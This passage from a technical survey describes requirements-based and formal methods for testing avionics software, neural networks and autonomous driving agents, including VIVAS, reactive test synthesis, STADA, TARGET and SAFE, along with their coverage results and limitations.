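The flight guidance study relied on a model of the whole mode logic. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (Sun, Brain and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that works without a model of the system. The University of Oxford, the engineering firms Altran and Rolls-Royce, and the testing company Rapita Systems developed it for low-level requirements, which describe individual functions in a program.

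Engineers write each requirement as a contract in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language for critical software. The contract has a precondition on the function's inputs and a postcondition on its result. For example, if a function takes an input P and returns its square root rounded down to a whole number r, the postcondition is r² ≤ P < (r + 1)².

The tool then builds a short program in which the inputs can have any values that their types and the precondition allow. The program omits the function's body and lets the result have any value that satisfies the postcondition. The bounded model checker CBMC searches for values that violate each trap property. Because the tool never reads the function's code, mistakes in that code cannot carry over into the tests.

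One example is a function that adds two numbers M and N between 0 and 10 but never returns more than 10. Its postcondition is that the result equals M + N if the sum is at most 10, and equals 10 otherwise. The tool distinguishes sums below, at and above 10, and results below, at and above the correct value. Six of these nine combinations contradict the postcondition, so no test exists for them. The other three could produce these tests:

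| Situation | M | N | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum below 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Sum exactly 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Sum above 10 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The tool labels each test with the situation and the requirement's line and column in the source file. If a postcondition permits several results, the implementation may return a different one from the solver's example, so the oracle checks the result against the postcondition.

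The test at exactly 10 comes from a rule that adds boundary values to MC/DC. For the condition "M ≥ 0 and N ≤ 1000", MC/DC alone gives three situations, while the extended rule gives eight because it treats equality separately from the values on either side. Engineers can also set a tolerance to request values just beyond a limit. A requirement about vehicles within 10 metres would then produce tests at 10 metres and very close to it.

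The partners tried the method on two Rolls-Royce components, a health monitor and a temperature sensor. The generated tests executed every statement in ten of the eleven subprograms and 68.75 per cent of the statements in the other. To close such gaps, the engineers had to refine the contracts and examine how the tool translated Ada into C, the language that CBMC reads. The results are encouraging but limited, because statement coverage is much weaker than the MC/DC that DO-178C requires for the most critical software, and the partners did not count faults.

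The study also did not measure how much time the method saved. Sun, Brain and colleagues estimate from experience that writing, debugging and reviewing tests by hand takes two days per function. For a project with 250,000 lines of code and 25 lines per function, they put the total at 50 person-years, but their assumptions give 20,000 days, or about 90 person-years at 220 working days a year. Rapita Systems reported in 2017 that the case study had reduced time and effort, but gave no figure. Any saving would depend on how long engineers take to write the contracts.

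### Proving requirements for small networks

Both methods are hard to apply to a network that recognises pedestrians. A formal model of its behaviour would have to include millions of weights, and searching it would quickly become intractable. Leaving out the network, as the contract method leaves out the function body, does not help, because the tool would still need a precondition defining which pixel values show a pedestrian, and nobody can write one.

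If a network is small and its inputs are measured quantities, engineers can try to prove that it meets the requirement for every input. They use a solver to search for an input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition. Any such input reveals a fault in the network, and the requirement is proved if the solver shows that none exists.

For example, the faulty two-neuron network from the section on neuron coverage should answer "no" for every x below 0.6. It answers "yes" when h₁ > h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − x). The solver searches for an x that satisfies both x < 0.6 and h₁ > h₂. If x is at most 0.5, h₁ is zero, so it cannot exceed h₂. If x is above 0.5, h₁ is x − 0.5 and h₂ is zero, so every x between 0.5 and 0.6 is a counterexample. If both neurons use 0.6 instead of 0.5, neither case has a solution, which proves that the network meets the requirement.

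Each ReLU can double the number of cases a solver must check, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle for general-purpose solvers. Guy Katz and colleagues reduced the problem with the specialised solver they introduced in *Reluplex* (2017). It first solves the linear equations for the weighted sums, temporarily allowing input and output values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. This let it handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

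Katz and colleagues tested the solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. A precondition such as "another aircraft is close and straight ahead" therefore becomes a range for each input. Each network scores five possible turn advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The researchers checked ten properties. Proofs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

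Verification tools have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of an annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The contest's ACAS Xu benchmark combines the networks and properties into 186 tasks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved every task, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. Two researchers built one of the three, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

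These proofs also have limits. Verification tools can contain bugs, and several entrants gave wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Many algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a counterexample very close to a limit may disappear when the network runs on different software. A proof about ACAS Xu covers each advisory separately, so it does not show that a sequence of advisories will keep two aircraft apart.

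Image networks are harder to verify. On networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that sort small photographs into 100 classes, the best tool solved 80 per cent of 200 tasks. Another set of 60 tasks used networks trained to make robustness easier to prove, but the organisers chose the tasks to include many hard cases, and the best tool solved 63 per cent. In a broader trial on the same networks, a leading tool left 5 per cent of 60,000 tasks unsolved after 1,000 seconds on each.

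But in most such tasks, the solver only checks whether a network keeps the correct label when the pixels of one photograph change slightly. Proving this for every photograph in a test set would still not prove that the network always detects pedestrians. That proof would need a definition of a pedestrian, which a faster solver cannot provide. Researchers who test driving systems therefore leave the network out of the formal model. They apply trap properties to a simplified model of the traffic situation and then run the real system in a simulator.

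## Generating scenarios from an abstract model of the system and its surroundings

An abstract model can describe the traffic around a self-driving car using just the lane, position and speed of each vehicle. A model checker can search this model for traffic situations worth testing. The tester then recreates each situation in a detailed simulator, where the real driving system controls the self-driving car.

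VIVAS, a testing framework for autonomous systems, follows this plan. The engineering company Solenix led its development for the European Space Agency (ESA) between May 2022 and June 2023, with the research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler and the company Trasys. Solenix's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023) describes the original framework, which the partners tested on a simulated Mars rover. Researchers at the institute then adapted it to self-driving cars. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta give the fullest account of that work in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*.

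### From the model to the monitor

VIVAS works in five stages:

1. **Symbolic model.** Engineers describe the surroundings and, more roughly, the autonomous system as variables with rules for how they change from one step to the next. They also write the properties to check in LTL, for example that the ego vehicle never crashes.
2. **Abstract scenarios.** The engineers choose the conditions that make a situation interesting, and a tool lists combinations of them. For each combination it writes a trap property, and the model checker's counterexample is a sequence of states in which the situation occurs.
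3. **Concrete scenarios.** The simulator needs exact values where the abstract scenario has only categories. If the abstract scenario takes place at dusk, for example, the tool picks a time between 16:00 and 22:00. One abstract scenario can therefore lead to many concrete ones.
4. **Simulation.** The real system, including its learned components, runs in the simulator, which records what happens.
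5. **Monitor.** Another program translates the recording back into the terms of the abstract model and checks it.

VIVAS generates the sequence of events itself. Other tools, such as Scenic and VerifAI, also run learned components in a simulator, but an engineer writes each scenario and the tool varies its details.

### Four possible verdicts

The monitor checks two things: whether the planned situation really occurred in the simulator, and whether the property held. This gives four possible verdicts:

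| | Property held | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Scenario realised** | the test passed | the system failed in the intended situation |
| **Scenario not realised** | the system behaved well in some other situation | the system failed in some other situation |

Suppose a test calls for another car to cut in ahead of the ego vehicle. In the simulator, the other car arrives late and changes lanes behind the ego vehicle, without a crash. The monitor detects that the scenario did not occur, so the run adds nothing to coverage. A tester who looked only for crashes would count the cut-in as tested.

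Goyal and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of coverage. Abstract coverage is the share of the listed situations for which the model checker found a scenario. Concrete coverage is the share that the simulator realised in at least one run. They exclude every run that did not realise its intended scenario, even if it realised another listed situation, because it can be hard to tell which situation such a run covered.

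The verdicts do not depend on an accurate model of the autonomous system, because VIVAS uses that model only to plan scenarios, and the monitor evaluates what the real system did in the simulator. If the ego vehicle keeps a steady speed in the model but brakes in the simulator, the planned cut-in may fail. The tester then loses some coverage, but the monitor does not report a pass for a situation that never happened. This matters because it is extremely difficult to write a model that is certain to include everything a neural network might do.

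The verdicts also depend on the engineers stating the property correctly, describing the surroundings adequately and translating the simulator's data into the right abstract terms. VIVAS treats the simulator as an accurate model of the vehicle and the world, so it cannot detect a fault that appears only on a real road.

### Trials on a simulated Mars rover

In the first space use case, a learned model predicts how long a rover's drive electronics need to warm up. A planner uses such predictions to decide what the rover can do in a day. In the simulations, the time and energy estimates suited collecting soil samples but seemed too high when the rover also had to drive, especially in good light.

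In the second use case, the rover photographed the terrain and looked for unusual objects. Its neural network had learned to reconstruct pictures of ordinary ground, and the rover flagged an image if the network reconstructed part of it badly. The partners ran 108 simulations, combining two routes, three times of day, three kinds of object and six object positions. According to ESA's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the rover detected the object in 60 of them (56 per cent), although the specification for the network alone was 80 per cent. It raised false alarms on 5 of 132 images (4 per cent), compared with 16 per cent in the specification.

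ESA attributes the lower detection rate to inaccuracies that appear only when the network works inside the whole system. Because false alarms were rare, the engineers could try to raise the detection rate by making the detector more sensitive and accepting a few more false alarms. But the images came from a grid of only nine squares, so they provide little evidence about false alarms on more varied ground. In a third use case, the rover left its route to examine an object and then resumed its plan. This worked for objects that were not too far away.

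### Eight cells around a car

For the highway study, Goyal and colleagues modelled three cars on a three-lane road. The ego vehicle stays in the middle lane, tries to drive at 5 metres per second and brakes if it would otherwise hit the car ahead. The other two cars start on either side of it. The model checker controls how they accelerate, brake and change lanes, within physical limits, but they must not crash into anything. Each step of the model lasts one second.

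The researchers divided the road around the ego vehicle into a three-by-three grid. The ego vehicle occupies the middle cell, which leaves eight for the other cars: three ahead, one on each side and three behind. The boundaries of the front cells depend on the ego vehicle's braking distance. At 5 metres per second, a front cell extends from about 10 to 24 metres ahead.

An abstract scenario specifies where both cars must be at two moments. The trap property has this form:

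¬F(car1 in A₁ ∧ car2 in A₂ ∧ X F(car1 in B₁ ∧ car2 in B₂))

Under the formula, the cars never reach cells B₁ and B₂ after reaching A₁ and A₂ at the same time. To refute it, the model checker has to find speeds and lane changes that take both cars from the first arrangement to the second without a collision.

Placing each of two cars in one of eight cells at two moments gives 8⁴ = 4,096 scenarios. Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of them, partly to avoid testing symmetrical situations twice. Removing symmetrical duplicates alone would leave at least 1,024, because swapping the two cars and mirroring left and right can merge at most four scenarios into one. The list of 144 therefore also reflects the researchers' judgement about which situations are interesting, and testing all of it would not cover the whole grid.

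The model checker found 142 of the 144 scenarios within 1,000 seconds each and the other two within 1,300, so abstract coverage was complete. The tool then translated each scenario into instructions for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. These instructions made each of the other cars drive a certain distance at a certain speed, change lanes or stand still. The ego vehicle received only a starting point and a destination 200 metres ahead.

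The researchers turned each scenario into 12 runs by combining four kinds of weather (a wet morning, sunset, clear noon and a rainy night) with three starting positions for the other cars (level with the ego vehicle, 4 metres behind it and 4 metres ahead). That made 1,728 runs for each driving agent. At an average of 5 to 10 minutes per run, testing one agent on a single computer would take 6 to 12 days.

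### How the four agents did

The four agents, Interfuser, TF++, TCP and LAV, were among the top six in a public CARLA competition. All use neural networks to interpret camera images and plan a path, and all except TCP also use lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The monitor checked that the ego vehicle reached its destination and never ran into a car in front of it, but ignored collisions from behind.

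| | Interfuser | TF++ | TCP | LAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios realised (of 144) | 90 | 86 | 64 | 35 |
| Scenarios realised with a frontal crash | 32 | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Runs that realised their scenario (of 1,728) | 816 | 610 | 235 | 231 |
| Runs with a frontal crash | 253 | 228 | 19 | 222 |
| Runs with a crash that also realised their scenario | 81 | 85 | 1 | 18 |

Abstract coverage was the same for every agent, but concrete coverage ranged from 24 to 63 per cent. Even this range reflects a lenient criterion, because a scenario counted as covered if only one of 12 runs succeeded. Interfuser realised its scenario in fewer than half of its runs.

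TCP had the fewest crashes, but it failed to reach its destination in more than 1,000 runs. It braked to a stop whenever another car came alongside. Testing only for crashes would miss this problem, which can be found by also requiring the car to reach its destination.

One of the scenarios that ended in a crash required the first car to be ahead of the ego vehicle on the left while the second was level with it on the right, and later required both to be ahead of it in its own lane. On the rainy night, the first car moved in front of Interfuser, and the second followed from the right at close range. Interfuser had located the first car correctly, but it kept accelerating while the second was entering its lane, and braked only after the impact. The same scenario did not end in a crash in the other three kinds of weather.

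Overall, the weather mattered less than that example suggests. Interfuser crashed in 69 runs at clear noon, which should be the easiest condition, and in 62 on the rainy night. The starting positions mattered far more. Interfuser crashed 160 times when the other cars started 4 metres behind, 55 times when they started level and 38 times when they started ahead. For TF++, 195 of the 228 crashes happened when the other cars started behind. The weather may have mattered less than it would on a real road, because in CARLA it affects only the cameras and does not make the road slippery.

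The abstract scenarios did not include this 4-metre difference, which mattered because cars that started further back cut in closer to the ego vehicle. In the symbolic model, cars in the same lane always stay more than 7 metres apart, but the simulator does not enforce this distance. Some of the crashes may therefore have been hard for any driver to avoid. The property "never crash" does not distinguish these from crashes caused by the agents' mistakes, so the crashes are better treated as runs to examine than counted as faults.

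The same applies to the 172 crashes in which Interfuser did not realise the planned scenario. They occurred in the simulator and may reveal faults, but they do not show how Interfuser handles the situations on the list. In some cases, the crash may have prevented the scenario from finishing.

### Why planned situations failed to occur

All 54 scenarios that Interfuser never realised were possible in the symbolic model. Goyal and colleagues give two main reasons why these scenarios failed in the simulator.

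First, the agents drove differently from the ego vehicle in the model. Their speed varied by up to 1 metre per second in either direction, while the other cars followed instructions that took no account of where the ego vehicle was. If the ego vehicle drives 1 metre per second too slowly for 14 seconds, it falls 14 metres behind, the length of a front cell, and a car that should have been in that cell is then beyond it. The effects were larger when TCP stopped or when LAV changed lanes at the start of a run for no apparent reason, as it sometimes did. Because of this behaviour, the first version of the study, *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and colleagues, 2023), left out both agents and tested only Interfuser.

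Second, the simulated cars moved differently from the modelled ones. The model limited acceleration to 5.6 metres per second squared and braking to 4.6, both estimated by the researchers from the literature. Some cars in CARLA reached 12 and 15 respectively. In the model, lanes have no width and a lane change takes one step, but a car in CARLA needed 9 metres of road to change lanes. These differences sometimes made the two other cars collide with each other.

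Goyal and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by linking the cells to the ego vehicle's braking distance and by extending each cell by 3 metres at both ends when the monitor checked a run. Compared with the first version of the study, coverage improved when the other cars started ahead or behind, but not when they started level. A more precise model would also help, but the model checker would take longer. In principle, the other cars could instead adjust to the ego vehicle's position during the run, but CARLA's scenario tool lacked the building blocks for this, and the researchers leave it to future work.

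### Tests that react to the system

Graebener, Badithela and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology have worked on this problem with robots. In *Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems* (2024), they point out that a test taken from a model checker's counterexample is inconclusive if the system deviates from the expected run. They instead generate a strategy that specifies how the test environment should respond to each choice the system might make.

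In an earlier paper, *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018), Bloem, Fey and colleagues also generated adaptive tests, which react to a system's behaviour. They tried them on a safety-critical satellite component, where the tests could detect bugs that random testing rarely finds. But their method needs a description of the faults to look for, which becomes unmanageable for complicated faults that involve many outputs. The Caltech researchers instead ask the tester to describe a situation.

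The tester writes two objectives in LTL. The system objective is the task the robot knows about, such as reaching an exit. The test objective, which the robot does not know about, is something the tester wants to observe on the way.

Suppose a robot must get from a hall to an exit through a room on the left or a room on the right, each with its own exit door. The tester wants the robot to cross both rooms, because one has a slippery floor and the other is dark. The tester can wait until the robot has chosen a room and then lock that room's exit door, so the robot has to go back through the hall and leave through the other room. Fixing the doors before the test doesn't force the robot to cross both rooms. If both exit doors are open, it will probably cross one room and leave. If only the left one is locked, it can leave through the right room without entering the left one. If both are locked,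 it can't reach the exit.

To find such a strategy automatically, the method builds a graph of everything that could happen in the test. Each node records where the robot is and how much of each objective it has achieved. Being in the left room after visiting only that room is therefore a different node from being there after visiting both rooms, so the test environment can lock the exit door in the first case and open it in the second. Locking a door removes, or cuts, an edge of the graph.

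The program has to cut every route on which the robot reaches its goal without meeting the test objective, but it should otherwise leave the robot as much freedom as possible. It therefore maximises this quantity:

F − (1 / |E|) · Σ dₑ

Here dₑ is 1 if the program cuts edge e and 0 otherwise, |E| is the number of edges, and F is the largest number of routes from start to goal that share no edge. Since F is a whole number and the second term stays below 1 as long as any edge remains, the program first preserves as many separate routes as it can and then avoids unnecessary cuts. In the example, it keeps two routes, left room first and right room first, and makes two cuts.

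To make sure that no shortcut remains, the program assigns a number μ between 0 and 1 to every node where the robot has not yet met the test objective, and to the goal nodes. The start has the value 1 and the goal has the value 0. For every edge from a node u to a node v among these nodes, the program must satisfy:

d₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ ≥ μᵤ − μᵥ

Along a shortcut, μ falls from 1 to 0, so the values of d on its edges must add up to at least 1. Each value is 0 or 1, so the program must cut at least one edge of every shortcut.

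Further constraints keep the test fair by ensuring that the robot always sees an open path to its goal, whatever it has done so far, since it is not told that the tester wants it to go elsewhere first. *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis*, a chapter of Badithela's doctoral thesis, proves that a correct robot can always pass the test and that every robot that completes its task also meets the test objective. By contrast, the scripted cars in the highway study often missed their planned positions even when the agent reached its destination.

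The test environment can carry out the cuts with fixed obstacles, doors that open and close, or a second robot in the way. If it uses a second robot, another algorithm searches for a way for that robot to be in the right place at the right time without causing a collision or permanently blocking the path. If it finds none, the program excludes that set of cuts and searches for another. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Graebener and colleagues nevertheless report that their program reliably handles problems with thousands of yes-or-no variables.

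The method developed in three stages. *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (Badithela and Murray, 2021) used only fixed obstacles and tried them on simulated grids. *Synthesizing Reactive Test Environments for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Graebener and colleagues, 2022) added obstacles that react and tested the movements of a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. That version was slow and could not guarantee that the best solution would meet the test objective. The 2024 version corrected both problems, and the software is available as an open-source package, Floras.

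The 2024 experiments used two four-legged robots, one as the system under test and the other, in some tests, as a moving obstacle. *Formal Methods for Test and Evaluation* (Graebener, 2024) lists hardware tests including a refuelling task, a Mars exploration task and a rescue task. The runs varied with the robot's decisions, but the strategy always steered the robot into the situation the tester wanted to see, such as running low on fuel or crossing difficult ground. These demonstrations show that physical robots can carry out the strategies, but they are weaker evidence of how many faults such tests would find in a robot that makes mistakes.

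The guarantees also depend on a finite model of the moves the robot can make. The tester does not need to know how the robot chooses among them, so a neural network can make the choice. But if the robot makes a move that is not in the model, the strategy has no planned response. VIVAS would still give a correct verdict on such a run.

Applying the method to a highway would take further work, because the basic version assumes that a robot can turn back when it finds its way blocked, and a car in fast traffic cannot. The thesis chapter describes two ways to drop this assumption: showing the system an obstacle before it becomes trapped, or checking after each cut that a path to the goal still exists.

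## Deriving scenarios from traffic rules

VIVAS plans its scenarios with a model of how cars move, and many of the scenarios failed because the simulated cars moved differently from the model. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no such model. It starts from a traffic rule written as a formula, lists the situations in which the rule applies, and builds simulations that steer a driving agent towards each one.

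### Rules about scene graphs

Traffic rules refer to vehicles, lanes and stop signs, but a driving agent receives pixels and laser measurements. A scene graph connects the two by representing the things in a scene as nodes and their spatial relations, such as "is ahead of", as edges. *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* introduced a framework that extracts these graphs from sensor data, and used it to monitor three leading CARLA agents for rule violations. In *Scene Flow Specifications*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2025) then introduced SceneFlow, a language for rules about how a scene changes over time.

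Each basic condition in SceneFlow is a statement about sets of nodes. For example, ego.aheadOf is the set of everything ahead of the ego vehicle, so the ego vehicle is behind a bicycle if this set contains one:

ego.aheadOf ∩ Bike ≠ ∅

LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for finite runs, combines such conditions into rules. With shorter names, the rule that Saha and colleagues use for overtaking a bicycle is:

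(behind ∧ safe ∧ F in_front) → X(safe U in_front)

If the ego vehicle starts a safe distance behind a bicycle and later gets in front of it, the vehicle must keep a safe distance from the next moment until it is in front. According to Saha and colleagues, SceneFlow can express 110 of the 114 rules that apply to a driving agent in one chapter of Virginia's driving code.

A run tests this rule only if the precondition becomes true, and the precondition includes overtaking, which only the driving agent can do.

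### Listing the ways a rule can apply

STADA separates the precondition from the postcondition. It plans tests from the precondition alone and needs the postcondition only to judge the result.

The precondition of the bicycle rule contains no "or", so it describes a single arrangement. Other preconditions contain an implicit "or". For example, one of the Virginia rules applies when the ego vehicle starts to follow another vehicle too closely. This means that three conditions (the vehicles are too close, they are in the same lane, and the ego vehicle is behind) are not all true at one moment but are all true at the next. The "or" comes from the earlier moment, when the first, second or third condition must be false.

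STADA splits every "A or B" into three mutually exclusive cases: only A is true, only B is true, or both are. The corresponding rule in UFC coverage, which adapts MC/DC to temporal formulas, requires only the first two. Three terms give seven cases: three with one condition false, three with two false, and one with all three false.

For each case, STADA builds relational graphs, which resemble scene graphs but have a label on each edge specifying when the relation must hold: at the start, at the next moment, eventually, or on one side of an "until". STADA begins with the ego vehicle and adds other objects, up to a limit the tester sets for each type. It then tries every way of connecting them through the relations in the rule. A condition with *m* relations and *n* candidate vehicles has 2ⁿᵐ combinations, so two relations give 16 combinations for two vehicles and 256 for four. STADA discards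 contradictory graphs, such as one with a car both ahead of and behind another, and removes structural duplicates.

The graph for the bicycle rule has two nodes. At the start, the bicycle is ahead of the car at a safe distance, and eventually the car is ahead of the bicycle.

### Steering the agent into the situation

STADA translates the relations that must hold at the start into Scenic, a language for describing randomly generated scenes. For instance, "near" becomes a distance of more than 10 and at most 16 metres. Scenic then generates positions that satisfy all the constraints.

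Next, each vehicle needs a route. STADA collects points on the road around the vehicle's starting position, keeps those that fit the graph as possible destinations, and searches further away if there are none. It computes several short paths to the chosen destination and selects a varied subset of them. If L is the set of paths already selected, the next one is the path p with the largest value of:

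(1 / |L|) · Σ D(p, q), summed over all paths q in L

D(p, q) is the average distance between the points of the two paths. A path that changes lanes therefore scores higher than a second path along the same lane.

During the simulation, the agent under test drives the ego vehicle, which STADA can influence only through the route. STADA adjusts the speed of the other vehicles at every step. It slows vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle and speeds up those behind it, by an amount that grows with their distance from it. The scripted cars in the highway study had no such feedback. STADA's adjustment makes an encounter more likely but, unlike the reactive tests for robots, comes with no guarantee.

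Finally, another program converts the recording into a sequence of scene graphs and checks whether the precondition held. If it did, the program can also check the postcondition. Saha and colleagues illustrate a run in which the car overtakes the bicycle but comes too close to it, which violates the rule.

### Three coverage measures

Saha and colleagues call each distinct way of satisfying a precondition a configuration, and they measure coverage at three levels of detail:

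- **Configuration coverage** is the share of configurations that occurred in at least one run.
- **One-flip coverage** counts only configurations in which exactly one condition changes between the earlier and the later moment. It applies to rules in which several conditions can change.
- **Rule coverage** records only whether any configuration of the rule occurred.

One-flip coverage resembles MC/DC. In the rule about following too closely, for example, the ego vehicle might be behind another vehicle in the same lane and then come too close. The moments before and after this change differ in one condition, which decides whether the rule applies. MC/DC would compare two separate tests, while STADA compares two moments in the same run.

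Four of the seven configurations of this rule are physically possible, and three of them change a single condition. A test suite containing only the run just described would therefore score 1 of 4 on the first measure, 1 of 3 on the second and 1 of 1 on the third.

### What STADA covered

Saha and colleagues took eight rules from Virginia traffic law and later added a relaxed version of one of them. They tested Interfuser and TF++, two of the agents from the highway study, in one CARLA town at noon in clear weather. The eight original rules produced 20 relational graphs. Each graph had two starting scenes, and each scene had two choices of paths, which made 80 simulations per agent.

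There were three baselines. The first placed the same number of vehicles at random, and the second placed ten times as many. In the third, ScenicNL, a language model wrote a Scenic program from an English description of the situation. The table compares STADA with the second baseline, which performed best of the three. STADA's results were the same for both agents.

| The rule applies when… | Feasible configurations | STADA | Dense random traffic (TF++ / Interfuser) |
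|---|---|---|---|
| another vehicle reaches the intersection first | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| both vehicles reach it in the same frame | 1 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| both are there at some later time (relaxed version) | 1 | 1 | 0 / 0 |
| an emergency vehicle is at the intersection | 1 | 1 | 0 / 0 |
| the ego vehicle starts following too closely | 4 | 4 | 2 / 1 |
| it starts following an emergency vehicle too closely | 4 | 3 | 1 / 2 |
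| it overtakes a bicycle | 1 | 1 | 0 / 0 |
| it overtakes a vehicle using the opposing lane | 1 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| it crosses an intersection from a given lane | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **12** | **5 / 5** |

STADA exceeded the best baseline's final score after 10 to 12 simulations. Extra traffic produces some situations by chance but rarely produces a specific one, and a crowded road can prevent lane changes. The other two baselines covered at most three configurations.

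The comparison with ScenicNL is weak evidence of what language models can do now. Saha and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and asked it for one program per rule. Three of the eight programs compiled, and the researchers counted the 44 missing simulations as empty.

The total of 12 out of 15 also includes the relaxed rule, which the researchers added after every method failed on the strict one. Without the relaxed rule, STADA covered 11 of 14 configurations.

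The coverage denominator also depends on judgement. The rules have 21 configurations, six of which Saha and colleagues treat as physically impossible. A model checker could prove that a configuration is impossible in a given model, but STADA has no such model. If an analyst wrongly ruled out a configuration, coverage would look higher than it was.

### Why some situations never occurred

The strict intersection rule uses the operator X, "in the next state", to require that neither vehicle is at the intersection in one state and both are there in the next. The simulation ran at 20 frames per second, so both vehicles had to arrive within the same twentieth of a second. Saha and colleagues replaced X with F, "eventually", and STADA then covered the rule. In the closest runs, both vehicles went from outside the intersection to being at it within 0.15 seconds for TF++ and 0.4 seconds for Interfuser.

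Neither formula captures two vehicles arriving at about the same time. The strict version changes meaning with the frame rate, and the relaxed version also applies when the other vehicle has been waiting for a minute. A time limit, such as FRET's "within 10 ticks", would be closer to how a driver understands the rule.

The other uncovered rule applies when the ego vehicle overtakes by moving into the opposing lane. STADA planned routes through that lane, but the agents had not learned this manoeuvre and stayed behind the vehicle ahead. An agent that never overtakes cannot break this rule, so the missing coverage is harmless as long as the agent stays the same. If developers later train it to drive less cautiously, it may start to overtake, and the earlier tests will not show whether it does so safely.

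All these results concern preconditions. Saha and colleagues do not report how often the agents broke the rules once those rules applied, so the study does not show that STADA finds more violations than random traffic does. A test can only find a violation of a rule if it meets the rule's precondition, but a test suite could cover every precondition and still miss a violation that depends on a particular speed or distance.

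### From the driver's handbook to a simulation

STADA needs someone to write each rule as a formula. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *TARGET*, start from the written rule instead and have a language model translate it. The model does not produce temporal logic, as it would in the proposed assistant REACT, but fills in a short form with a limited vocabulary. A rule about giving way at an intersection might become:

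```
road type:          intersection
ego vehicle:        car, goes forward, behind the intersection
other vehicle:      car, goes forward, left of the ego vehicle
expected behaviour: yield, keep lane
```

An ordinary program then searches the simulator's map for a road that fits the description and a nearby route for the other vehicle. It reports failure if the map has no suitable place. The last line of the form supplies the oracle.

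*TARGET* (2023), an early version of the paper, gives detailed results for 98 rules from the Texas driver's handbook. The researchers excluded parking rules and rules that depend on a picture. They wrote the correct form for each rule by hand and compared it with GPT-4's output. With a single extraction step, GPT-4 filled in 71 forms without error. Checking the extracted content raised this only to 73, but a further step that aligned the output with the form's syntax raised it to 90.

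A syntax check cannot catch some of the remaining errors, because GPT-4 used permitted words in the wrong way. For example, it might place the intersection "in front" of the car when the form called for the car to be "behind" the intersection. It also sometimes confused what a driver is doing with what the rule requires the driver to do.

A correct form can still produce an incorrect scene. CARLA could represent only 54 of the 98 rules, even after the researchers added traffic signs and railway tracks to its maps. Students watched 75 of the simulated scenarios and compared them with the rules. For 50 of the scenarios, every student saw at least a partial match. The researchers traced many of the mismatches to the simulator, where wet roads did not look wet and the map data labelled most broken lines as solid.

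These scenarios exposed bad driving. In 217 scenarios, the agent LAV collided only twice but ran out of time 70 times, because it often slowed down or stopped at empty intersections. In the highway study, where other cars cut in, LAV crashed far more often. A low crash rate in one set of scenarios is therefore weak evidence that an agent will rarely crash in another.

The journal version, *TARGET* (2025), reports 610 rule violations, collisions and timeouts from testing seven driving systems in 284 scenarios. This total is not a count of separate faults. Developers confirmed two of these as genuine issues.

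### Scenarios from accident reports

Scenarios can also be derived from accident reports, which, unlike traffic rules, describe how traffic actually goes wrong. *SAFE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates scenarios from reports in a US government crash database, which combine a written summary with a sketch. A language model first identifies the type of road and the vehicles' directions. A program then retrieves a worked example for that type of road and adds it to a second, more detailed prompt. After each step, the model checks its answer against the report, and the program repeats the step if the check fails.

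Two people independently described 13 of the reports, then agreed on a reference description of each. On average over five runs, SAFE described the weather and time of day correctly in every report, the road in 93.8 per cent and the vehicles in 80 per cent. In one case it misread a blurry sketch and reversed a car's direction of travel. The measure does not penalise invented objects.

When Luo and colleagues removed the worked examples, the share of reports with no error fell from 80 to 10.3 per cent. When they also removed the self-check, the share was 12.8 per cent, a difference of one report in 39 attempts. They did not remove the self-check alone, so the experiment does not show how much it helps the complete system.

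SAFE reproduced 15 of 50 crashes on average in one simulator. In another, it reproduced 17 of 19 selected crashes, while AC3R, an older tool without a language model, reproduced 16. AC3R could not process the other 31 reports, so the language model's main benefit was handling more kinds of report. Timing was a problem here too. In one failed reproduction, both cars made the right movements but did not reach the same point at the same time.

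Another tool, *SoVAR* (2024), turns accident descriptions into trajectories. A language model extracts the details of an accident, and the tool then solves a set of driving constraints to find trajectories that fit the road. This lets it transfer an accident to a road with a different layout. It found collisions in Baidu's Apollo driving system. Tu and Zhang's TrafficComposer (2025) creates scenarios from a written description and a picture of the traffic. They propose these scenarios as starting points for tools that search for failures.

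*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) extended TARGET to accident reports and generated 2,000 variants of each scenario, with different speeds and positions. Judged against handwritten references for 50 cases, the model, GPT-4o mini, was fully accurate on the surroundings and the road and 97 to 98 per cent accurate on the vehicles and traffic rules. These figures are not directly comparable with SAFE's, because SAFE counts a whole category as wrong if any field in it is wrong.

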